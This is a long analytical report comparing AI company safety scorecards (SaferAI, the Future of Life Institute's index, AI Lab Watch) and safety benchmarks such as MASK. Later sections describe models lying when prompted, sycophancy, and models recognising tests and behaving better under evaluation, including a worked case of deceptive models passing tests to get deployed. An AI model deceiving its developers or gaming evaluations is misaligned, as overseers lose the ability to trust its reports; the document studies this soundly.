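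A promise to stop development or deployment when safeguards fall short is worth up to 3.25 points. Anthropic earned half of those points under the May 2025 version of its policy, before it removed its unconditional promise to pause. If it lost the points it earned and nothing else changed, its total would fall from 34% to about 33%, just behind OpenAI and eight points ahead of G42. A reader who looked only at the total would hardly notice the promise had been removed.

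### Points for writing

The main limit of SaferAI's ratings, which SaferAI states, is that a company gets credit for writing down a commitment even if the commitment is badly designed or the company doesn't keep it. A company could earn marks for defining a danger threshold but set it so high that no model reaches it before causing harm. A company with careful staff and a short document may score lower than a careless company with a long one.

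xAI provides an example. It got 75% for its promises to tell the public about the risks of its models. SaferAI itself points out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

News reports can easily mistake the ratings for a measure of what companies have implemented. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier release of the ratings, said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, but the raters had read only documents. The mistake is understandable, since SaferAI's own definition of a perfect score includes the words "Implementation is exemplary".

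How much could a company gain by drafting alone? Suppose Amazon added one sentence to its framework: "We will accept no more than a 1% chance per year that our models cause over $500 million in damage." This gives a severity and a probability, and one tolerance can cover every kind of risk. If the raters gave it full marks on the three indicators for defining a tolerance, Amazon would gain

(100 − 8.3) × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 points.

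Amazon's total would rise from 18% to 24% without any extra testing, and the company would move from seventh place to a tie with G42 for third. It would come fourth even if the raters gave the sentence only 75%.

The best argument for rewarding such a sentence is that people could use it to hold the company to account. An employee could ask who had estimated the 1%, and a journalist could ask again after the next release. California's SB 53 also makes companies liable for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a regulator can enforce "we will" much more easily than "we may".

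That law could also lead companies to promise less in their frameworks, because they can't break a promise they haven't made. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework included a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies. The August version says "we may notify" instead, and xAI lost marks for the change. The ratings are useful here because they visibly penalize vague commitments, which the law gives companies a reason to prefer.

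The defence works better for promises about actions than for promises about probabilities. If a company promises to test a model every six months, anyone with access to its records can check. A promise to keep the annual risk below 1% is harder to verify, because a few years without an incident wouldn't show that the risk was that low. Someone would have to estimate it independently, and the methods for doing so are immature. In its ratings, SaferAI asks companies for numbers that its own researchers are still working out how to produce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which SaferAI also published, reviews five research traditions, draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and sets out an agenda of open questions.

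### Scores from different editions

SaferAI first rated companies in October 2024, when it counted every public document, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. It now counts only frameworks. It made the change partly because companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything could have favoured the largest companies, and partly because a research paper may describe something that a company did only once.

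Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. This does not establish that either company got worse, because SaferAI had changed its method. The change probably lowered their scores more than most other companies' because both publish a great deal of research. Both had also weakened their frameworks. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard a week before releasing a model that required it, and Google DeepMind had replaced a fixed schedule for testing its models with a promise of "regular" tests. SaferAI would have to rescore the old frameworks with the new method to separate the two causes.

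Comparisons from July 2025 onward are more reliable because SaferAI has kept the same 65 indicators. xAI fell from 18% to 16% after revising its framework in August. Anthropic and Meta each fell by one percentage point, which could just reflect SaferAI rescoring the same text. OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%.

Google DeepMind's overall score did not change, even though SaferAI deducted marks for five changes in the September 2025 version of the company's framework. For one threshold on automated AI research, the old version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress, while the new version refers only to "historical rates". The new version also replaces three named councils that would review decisions with an "appropriate governance function", and it allows the company to consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors. Gains elsewhere must have offset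 the deductions, or the deductions were too small to change the total. The notes on each indicator are therefore far more informative than the overall score.

Several companies have also since replaced the documents that SaferAI rated. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy. Ratings of the newer documents would still assess stated commitments, which the Future of Life Institute called "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" in July 2026.

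### Would a better framework mean less risk?

SaferAI makes one claim about safety itself. It argues that if the quality of frameworks correlates with risk reduction, moving the typical company from 18% to the peer ceiling could substantially improve safety.

A correlation between high scores and low risk would not be enough to support this conclusion. The two could go together just because careful companies write careful frameworks, which is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism. For the conclusion to hold, the text of the frameworks has to change what people do.

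Comparing the twelve companies wouldn't settle whether higher scores mean less harm. With so few companies, a correlation between their scores and some measure of harm would have to be about 0.58 or stronger to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The leading developers also have more capable models and more users, so they could have both the best frameworks and the most accidents.

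It would be more useful to check whether a company's practice changes when it revises its framework. SaferAI suggests comparing commitments with practice through model reports, case studies and interviews, and the revisions are good places to start. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, once had a fixed schedule for testing, which the company later dropped. If the gaps between its tests then grew longer, and nothing else explained the delay, the schedule had probably made the company test more often. If it tested just as often, the company had received marks for a schedule that didn't affect its testing. A dozen such comparisons across several companies would be decent evidence on whether frameworks change practice, though someone would still have to show that the extra tests caught dangers the company would otherwise have missed.

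## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade what AI companies do as well as what they write. Its AI Safety Index covers each company's safety frameworks, the tests it runs before releasing a model, the harm its products have done, and how it treats employees who raise concerns. Each company gets a letter grade. The latest edition came out in July 2026, and the institute still listed it as current in early December.

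### How seven reviewers produce a grade

The Institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains. For each indicator they compiled an evidence sheet on every company, drawing on research papers, news reports and the company's own documents up to 3 June 2026. The sheets also summarise relevant Chinese, European and American rules, partly so that reviewers don't judge Chinese companies by Western habits of voluntary disclosure. In April the staff sent each company a survey of about 35 questions on matters that outsiders rarely see, such as how long external testers had access to a model.

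Seven outside experts then graded the companies. Most are professors who work on AI, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and one, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in each domain within their expertise. No formula turns indicators into grades, so a reviewer can treat one indicator as decisive and ignore another, but reviewers get a written scale for each domain. On the scale for safety frameworks, for example, a B means a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight but minor gaps, and a C means a basic one without clear thresholds or detail on governance.

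The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus worth 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. The table shows the domains and Anthropic's results in the last two editions.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what reviewers consider | Anthropic, December 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
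|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; outside testing before release | B | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks; serious incidents; military use | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D | D+ |
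| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; protection of whistleblowers | B- | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure of how models should behave; incident reports; positions on regulation | A- | B+ |

### The results

No company got more than a C+ in either edition.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
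| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Both times |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D | Both times |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F | July only |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | Neither time |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F | December only |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | Neither time |
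| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | No |

The index has changed with every edition. According to the Future of Life Institute, seven experts graded six companies in the first edition, in late 2024, and six experts graded seven companies in July 2025. In December 2025, eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The two indicators added since then, both under current harms, cover military work and how companies respond to serious incidents.

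DeepSeek's score fell the most, by 0.55 points. The Institute's summary of the reviewers' comments mentions DeepSeek's poor benchmark results but doesn't describe any deterioration at the company large enough to explain the fall. Part of the fall may come from how reviewers treated missing evidence. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. One reviewer may give a D for missing evidence where another gives an F.

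A company with an F isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with a C, because the reviewers hold every company to the same standard of practice, whatever its models can do. A careful company with a very capable model may pose more risk than a careless company with a weak one. The evidence sheets describe Anthropic as having the strongest model at the time and as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities.

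### Working out Anthropic's grade

Anthropic's six letters from July average

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55,

but its published score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding. The Institute averages the unrounded domain scores, and each letter covers a range of them. It also evidently rounds down, since xAI's 0.65 earned an F although it is only 0.05 short of a D-. For all nine companies, the average of the letters is lower than the published score, by between 0.06 and 0.31 points.

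Rounding scores to letter grades can make tiny changes look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points. The Institute's report also gives OpenAI's July grade as C+ in one place and C in others.

The equal weights matter more. Existential safety counts for a sixth of the total, the same as the domain that includes watermarks on AI-made images. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophes might want it to count for half. Anthropic's average would then be

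0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 5 = 2.05,

which is a C. Using the unrounded scores, it would be somewhere between 2.12 and 2.28, still a C. Anthropic would still come first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The order of the top three companies therefore depends much less on the weights than their grades do.

### Why the score barely moved when the pledge did

Between the two editions, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this withdrawal had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's total fell by only 0.01 points, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-.

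The grading scale could explain the rise. It covers risk identification, thresholds, safeguards, oversight and documentation, but not whether a company will stop regardless of what its competitors do. Reviewers judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and gave it credit for its outside reviews. A reviewer could disapprove of the retreat and still raise the grade, because the document had improved in areas the scale covers.

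Averaging also makes the total insensitive to changes in individual domains. All six of Anthropic's letters changed, four for the better and two for the worse, and the changes almost cancelled out. If every reviewer had lowered Anthropic's grades for both safety frameworks and existential safety by another full letter, the total would have fallen by 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33 points to 2.33, still a C+. The actual fall of 0.01 is about what would happen if one of seven reviewers marked one domain one step lower, since 0.3 ÷ (7 × 6) ≈ 0.007.

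The panel also changed, with two of December's eight reviewers leaving and one joining. If the two who left had graded half a point lower than everyone else, their departure alone would have raised scores by 2 × 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.13 points, enough to hide a real decline of the same size. They could equally have graded higher than the rest, in which case their departure would have lowered scores. The Institute could settle this without revealing individual grades by publishing separate averages for the six reviewers who served both times.

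The two new indicators probably had little to do with it. Both are in the current-harms domain, and without that domain Anthropic's letter grades average 2.52 in July and 2.54 in December.

Reviewers may also have compared companies with one another, even though the scale is absolute. In that case, Anthropic would have kept its lead, because they thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated as well. But the grading scale and the averaging are enough to explain the steady score, and they would have the same effect with any panel.

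### Points for agreeing with the grader

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern the Institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

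This indicator's definition describes the statement as an open letter from a broad coalition, without naming its organiser. Elsewhere in the same report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls it "the FLI's superintelligence statement". The web page for *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's announcement of the December edition, also lists the statement among the Institute's projects. The Institute is therefore grading companies partly on whether they support its own campaign.

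Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's had signed. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had also signed.

If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, a signature that took a company from zero to full marks on one of them would add 4.0 ÷ 10 = 0.4 points to its domain score. If every reviewer scored it this way, the company's total would rise by about 0.07 points. That could change the ranking only between Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 points apart, but it would be enough to raise Anthropic to a B- and OpenAI back to a C+. Reviewers choose their own weights, so some may have ignored the statement.

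The indicator mainly measures agreement with the Institute, though there is a case for including it. A company that publicly supports a ban on something it is trying to build accepts a disadvantage and helps to spread a norm of restraint. But a company might reject the statement because it thinks careless competitors would ignore a ban, which is little evidence of how carefully it tests its own models. Support for the statement can also be weakly connected to safety practice. Z.ai's chief executive signed, but the company has no published safety framework, told the Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing before its model's release, and got an F for existential safety.

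Companies also score higher on information sharing if they lobby for stronger safety rules. Reviewers credited Anthropic's policy work, which includes a $20 million donation to a group that supports AI regulation, and criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for hostility to such rules. It is reasonable to grade lobbying, since it can affect risk by changing the law, but someone who sees a B+ for information sharing would probably take it as a grade for openness.

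### What the survey adds

The survey indicator is easier to defend, because the answers include information that outsiders would struggle to find. OpenAI disclosed that external safety tests of its model finished only after many employees had begun using it. It also said it has no written requirement to tell any outside body when a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Neither answer makes OpenAI look good, which suggests that the survey is not just publicity for the companies.

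Five companies answered the survey in each edition, but not the same five. Meta answered in July after skipping the previous survey, and its total rose by 0.22 points. xAI answered the previous survey but not the July one, and its total fell by 0.52 points. By the same estimate as for the statement, credit for answering is worth only about 0.07 points, so it can't explain most of either change. Losing the evidence that answers provide could lower a score by more, but xAI's governance grade fell from D to F even though the July evidence sheets still described its earlier answers about whistleblowing.

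Some of the material contains mistakes. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the evidence sheet lists it as still in progress. For one question, the published survey gives the same answer for OpenAI as for Google DeepMind, a reply about Google's model Gemini 3.1 Pro. In that reply, Google DeepMind chose the option saying that its documentation described all late changes to the model, then contradicted this by adding that the changes were missing from this model's summary. These are small errors in a long document, but the reviewers depend on the Institute's staff to get such details right.

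### What outsiders and reviewers cannot see

The study that scored the White House pledges reports how often its two scorers agreed. Nobody outside the Institute can calculate agreement among the AI Safety Index's reviewers, because their individual grades are confidential. The Institute also does not say how many reviewers graded each domain.

For example, if seven reviewers' grades for a company in one domain have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, or about two steps, the standard error of their average would be 0.7 ÷ √7 ≈ 0.26 points. If their disagreements were unrelated from one domain to the next, the standard error of the six-domain average would shrink to 0.26 ÷ √6 ≈ 0.11, but if the same reviewers were harsh in every domain, it would stay at 0.26.

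A reviewer who is equally harsh on everyone doesn't change the order of the companies, so the ranking is more reliable than the grades. Google DeepMind's lead of 0.69 points over Meta would be hard to attribute to chance, but Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is too small to be meaningful. If the index published the spread of reviewers' grades in each domain, readers could better judge which leads are large enough to matter, and the reviewers could stay anonymous.

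Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about companies that fund or employ people in their field. But it prevents anyone from checking whether reviewers who campaign for strict rules grade differently from those who don't. This matters because the Institute itself launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026.

The Institute acknowledges several other limits. It cannot independently verify companies' claims, so it has to assume official reports are truthful. It cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Its method may also undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

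The Institute compared what leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said in public with their companies' commercial conduct and lobbying, and found that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice. This finding is also a reason to trust the index less, because the Institute grades written safety frameworks in one of the six domains and counts written plans and policies in others.

Two domains are meant to measure practice instead. Risk assessment covers tests that companies have carried out, and current harms covers results. Averaging the letter grades for these two domains gives Anthropic 2.5, OpenAI and Google DeepMind 2.15 each, Meta 1.0, Z.ai and Alibaba 0.85 each, xAI and DeepSeek 0.35 each, and Mistral zero. Apart from the ties, the companies rank in the same order as in the full index. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the evidence on testing comes largely from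 the companies' own reports, and a reviewer's general opinion of a company may influence every grade.

The whistleblowing indicators are a better example of checking what companies say against what they do. The Institute assesses the written policies against 29 criteria, and a separate indicator covers what has happened to people who spoke up. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. Meta's written policy was reasonable, for example, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred someone from criticising Meta, which a rating based only on documents would have missed.

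### What companies did after the grades

The Institute argues that the industry can no longer rely on governing itself. Its index collects companies' scattered promises and claims so that specialists and the public can compare them, and it recommends improvements to each company. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, hopes this will start a "race to the top". He told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and he took responses from more than half of them as a sign that they care. However, the number of companies responding had stayed at five since December, while the index had grown from eight companies to nine. Axios reported no decision that had changed because of the survey.

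Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let others download their models. It told Axios that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit for certain indicators, such as whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release their models' weights, and all three scored higher. The evidence sheets even list such releases as a way of supporting outside researchers. Releasing a model also doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

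A more informative check is to compare the Future of Life Institute's December advice with what companies had done by June.

| Advice in December 2025 | Position by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba should answer the survey | Meta did; the other two did not |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba should publish safety frameworks | None did |
| The same three should publish whistleblowing policies | None did |
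| Meta should sign the EU Code of Practice | Meta had not signed |
| Anthropic and OpenAI should make their danger thresholds measurable | The Institute repeated the advice to both |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind should lobby less against state safety laws | OpenAI endorsed Illinois's bill; a trade association that includes Google opposed it |

The reviewers were not convinced that OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill was a success. They criticised the company for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. They also pointed to its connection with Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped to start. The fund has raised over $125 million and opposes rules such as compulsory testing before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such groups.

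Meta improved the most. It published its fuller framework and had several outside organisations test its new model. But it had replaced its AI leadership in 2025, and the Institute itself links the company's new interest in catastrophic risks to that change. Approaching legal deadlines gave Meta another reason to act.

The clearest change in practice is Anthropic's publication of its whistleblowing policy. In December the Institute praised the company for sharing details of the policy and promising to publish it soon, and by July the policy was public. Anthropic made that promise before it received the December grade, so the grade can't have caused it. The promise might have been prompted by the Institute's questions or by California's SB 53, which has protected whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026.

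The Institute could measure its influence better by writing forty recommendations for the next edition, publishing a random half, and keeping the rest sealed until the edition after that. If companies then followed eight of the twenty published recommendations and two of the sealed ones, publication would probably have caused about six of the changes. If they followed eight of each, they would probably have made the changes anyway.

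## Safety benchmarks used as evidence of safety

The Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms depend partly on *safety benchmarks*. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. One might contain several hundred requests for help with crimes and measure the share the model refuses. Benchmarks test the model itself, so they give more direct evidence about the hazard than a pledge or written framework does.

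Four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of benchmarks that other organisations maintain.

| Benchmark set | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM Safety | Robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour |
| Stanford's AIR-Bench | Safety and security, judged against government rules and company policies |
| TrustLLM | Trustworthiness, including safety, ethics and fit with human values |
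| Center for AI Safety dashboard | Resistance to misuse, appropriate refusals, calibration, honesty under pressure and ethical restraint |

Reviewers choose how much each indicator counts. If a reviewer weighted all nine equally, the four benchmark sets would make up 44% of the current harms domain and about 7% of a company's total. They matter most to companies with low grades in the other domains. Alibaba's six letter grades add up to 4.1 points, of which 1.7 come from its C- for current harms, and the Future of Life Institute singled out the company's benchmark results as better than expected.

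The Institute advises readers to treat benchmark results as "a floor" and not as a full picture of harm. Most of these tests are easier than real misuse, which is one reason for caution. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the AILuminate benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to trick it.

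### The safetywashing test

Many safety benchmarks may also measure little more than how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility. The title is the team's term for presenting a capability improvement as progress on safety. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which also runs the dashboard in the table above.

The three-step procedure used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

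1. They put the results in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They found the weighted combination of the columns that spreads the models out the most, which statisticians call the first principal component, or PC₁. The capability score of model *i* is then (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.
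3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%. If five models kept the same order except that the top two swapped places, the correlation would be 90%.

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 40% low.

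| Safety benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the answer the user prefers | −67% |

A company could therefore expect its scores on the first two benchmarks to rise whenever it trained a larger model, even if it did no safety work. ETHICS tests whether a model can tell right from wrong, which a dishonest person can also do. More capable models tended to do worse on the last two benchmarks. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the study, says that around half of the benchmarks had a high correlation.

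The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are

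0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09,

where lower is better. The second model looks much better calibrated only because it knows more. Among the chat models, Brier scores tracked accuracy at 95.5%. For another measure, which looks only at the gap between confidence and accuracy, the figure was 20.1%.

Companies have presented scores that correlate with capability as evidence of safety. The bias benchmark BBQ uses ambiguous questions to test for prejudice and, for comparison, includes questions whose answers are stated in the text. Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind presented results on the comparison questions as a safety metric, although those results correlate with capability at 77%.

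### What the correlations leave open

The correlations are imprecise. If the 26 models were an independent random sample, a measured correlation of 40% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%. Several models come from the same families, which increases the uncertainty. The high correlations are more certain, since a measured 82% would still imply a true value of at least about 63%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may differ for today's models.

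More capable models are also usually newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability contributed nothing to the safety scores. Ren and colleagues partly address this by also examining *base models*, which have not yet been trained to be chat assistants. Among those models, TruthfulQA scores still had a 70% correlation with capability.

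A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, either. A benchmark that gave out random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

The most important reply is that some gains in capability make a system safer. A model that reads a prescription correctly is less likely to poison someone. Ren and colleagues accept this point, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had also made. A better score may be good news for a hospital choosing a model, whatever caused the improvement. But the score is nearly useless to a funder who wants to know whether a safety team or a campaign made a difference, because it would probably have risen anyway.

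The funder could instead compare each model with others of similar capability. If such models average 70 on a benchmark and one company's model gets 78, the extra eight points might come from safety work. Where scores tend to worsen with capability, as with sycophancy, a company whose scores stay the same as its models become more capable may have done useful safety work.

Safety and capability can also change in opposite directions during training. Stanford HAI describes recent studies in which techniques for improving one desirable property consistently made others worse, with some safety gains coming with lower accuracy. These findings support Ren and colleagues' recommendation to measure safety and capability separately.

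### xAI's 50% threshold

In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark designed to separate honesty from accuracy. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on a model keeping "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". This was the framework's only numerical threshold for the risk of losing control of a model.

MASK measures dishonesty with 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact neutrally. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

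Within about a week, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (xAI, 2025) describes as a coding model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, reports that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. xAI's safety framework made no exception for these reasons, though they may be good ones.

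Later models' results are hard to compare because xAI changed the test.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Original |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Original |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Original |
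| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and those for Grok 4.1 come from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). With reasoning, Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. On 1,000 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a model with a true rate of 49% would fail roughly one time in four on a new set of similar questions.

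xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls that model significantly more honest than Grok 4, but doesn't explain how xAI had modified the test. By August 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) was using MASK-Rectified, which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is a sensible correction, since an actor who claims to be a zookeeper isn't deceiving anyone. But nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the fall from 27% to under 2% came from the models and how much from the scoring. xAI could settle this by rescoring Grok 4.20 with the new rules.

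### What the threshold says about losing control

Even on the original test, the 50% threshold is more lenient than it seems, because refusals and evasions don't count as lies. The AI Lab Watch post reports that Grok 2 gave 63% lies, 14% honest answers and 23% evasions or similar responses. A model with 45% lies, 15% honest answers and 40% evasions would pass, even though three-quarters of its non-evasive answers were lies.

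The larger problem is that MASK measures lying that a model's instructions push it into, so it tests whether the model puts obedience ahead of honesty. That has some bearing on control, since developers may need to rely on a model's account of what it has done. But people who worry about losing control mostly fear a model that secretly pursues its own aims. As the post points out, such a model would have every reason to answer honestly in a test so that its developer would deploy it. A low dishonesty rate is therefore hardly any evidence that a model has no hidden aims, though a high one is still a bad sign.

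xAI deserves some credit for publishing a number, since outsiders could notice the breach only because there was one. xAI (2025) repeated the threshold word for word in its December revision. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, however, xAI (2026) removed both the threshold and any mention of MASK. The company now promises to go ahead only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable", and gives no figure for losing control. It still says it measures deception, but no test result could show that it had broken this rule.

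xAI's tests of sycophancy are another reason not to rely on a single benchmark. On one that Anthropic devised, Grok 4.20 changed its answer to suit the user 4% of the time, down from 7% for Grok 4. On xAI's own test, built from real users' conversations, the rate was 35%, against 36% for Grok 4. Anyone who saw only the first result would conclude that sycophancy had fallen by almost half.

### When a model recognises the test

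xAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model may behave differently, intentionally or not, if it can tell that it is being tested. The mammoth question would probably give itself away to any recent model.

There is some direct evidence that models recognise when they are being tested. In xAI's automated audits of Grok 4.20, the model mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test. xAI acknowledges that this doesn't rule out awareness that the model never put into words, so 9% is better read as a minimum. Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of the same thing in Claude Opus 4.8, along with a tendency to reason about how its answers would be graded. Anthropic found only modest effects on the model's behaviour, so good test results are still evidence of safety, but they deserve less trust.

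Passing a deception test is weaker evidence of safety when deceptive models recognise the test more often. Suppose that 10% of models would seriously deceive their developers, and that a test catches 80% of those that don't recognise it. Those that do recognise it behave well and pass, as do all honest models. If no deceptive model recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 2%. If deceptive models recognise it half the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, the chance stays above 9%, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

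Differences in how often models recognise tests can also change how companies rank on a scorecard. Two models might each misbehave in 10% of real conversations. If the first recognises 80% of test questions and behaves well on those, its measured rate is 2%. If the second recognises only 20%, its measured rate is 8%, so it looks four times worse although the two are equally safe. More capable models are probably better at spotting tests, so they could score better on a benchmark without making anyone safer.

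Testers can estimate the size of this effect by running the same scenarios twice, once in an obviously artificial form and once disguised as ordinary work. If a model lies in 5% of the artificial cases and 20% of the disguised ones, a rating should use the 20% figure, which may still be too low if the model recognized some of the disguised cases as tests.

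## Whether the scorecards agree with each other and with later events

If scorecards measure how careful AI companies are, they should rank the companies in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and the companies at the top should have fewer problems later (predictive validity). Anyone can check both with published figures, but the results are imprecise because few companies appear on several scorecards.

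### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, in 2024, on his own and without funding. He listed actions that companies could take to make an AI catastrophe less likely, collected public information on what they were doing, and scored them as percentages. He weighted the criteria by how important they were for safety and how informative they were, and called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls".

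In 2025 he redid the content from scratch, as he announced in *i made a new safety scorecard*. The table gives Stein-Perlman's (2025) scores for five companies that the other scorecards also cover. All figures are percentages, and the last row is a simple average of the seven categories.

| Category | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 44 | 29 | 34 | 6 | 6 |
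| Preparing for models that scheme against their developers | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety research and help for outside researchers | 70 | 52 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Preventing catastrophic misuse | 14 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Protecting model weights and code | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 |
| Planning for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
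| Simple average | 26 | 20 | 16 | 5 | 5 |

Stein-Perlman's own weighted totals for Google DeepMind and Meta were also 20% and 5%. SaferAI had put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%. The results differ mainly because SaferAI scores only the text of a safety framework, and by its criteria Meta's text was about as good as Google DeepMind's. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch also covers what companies do. Meta scored above zero in only three of its seven categories, and most of its points came from research.

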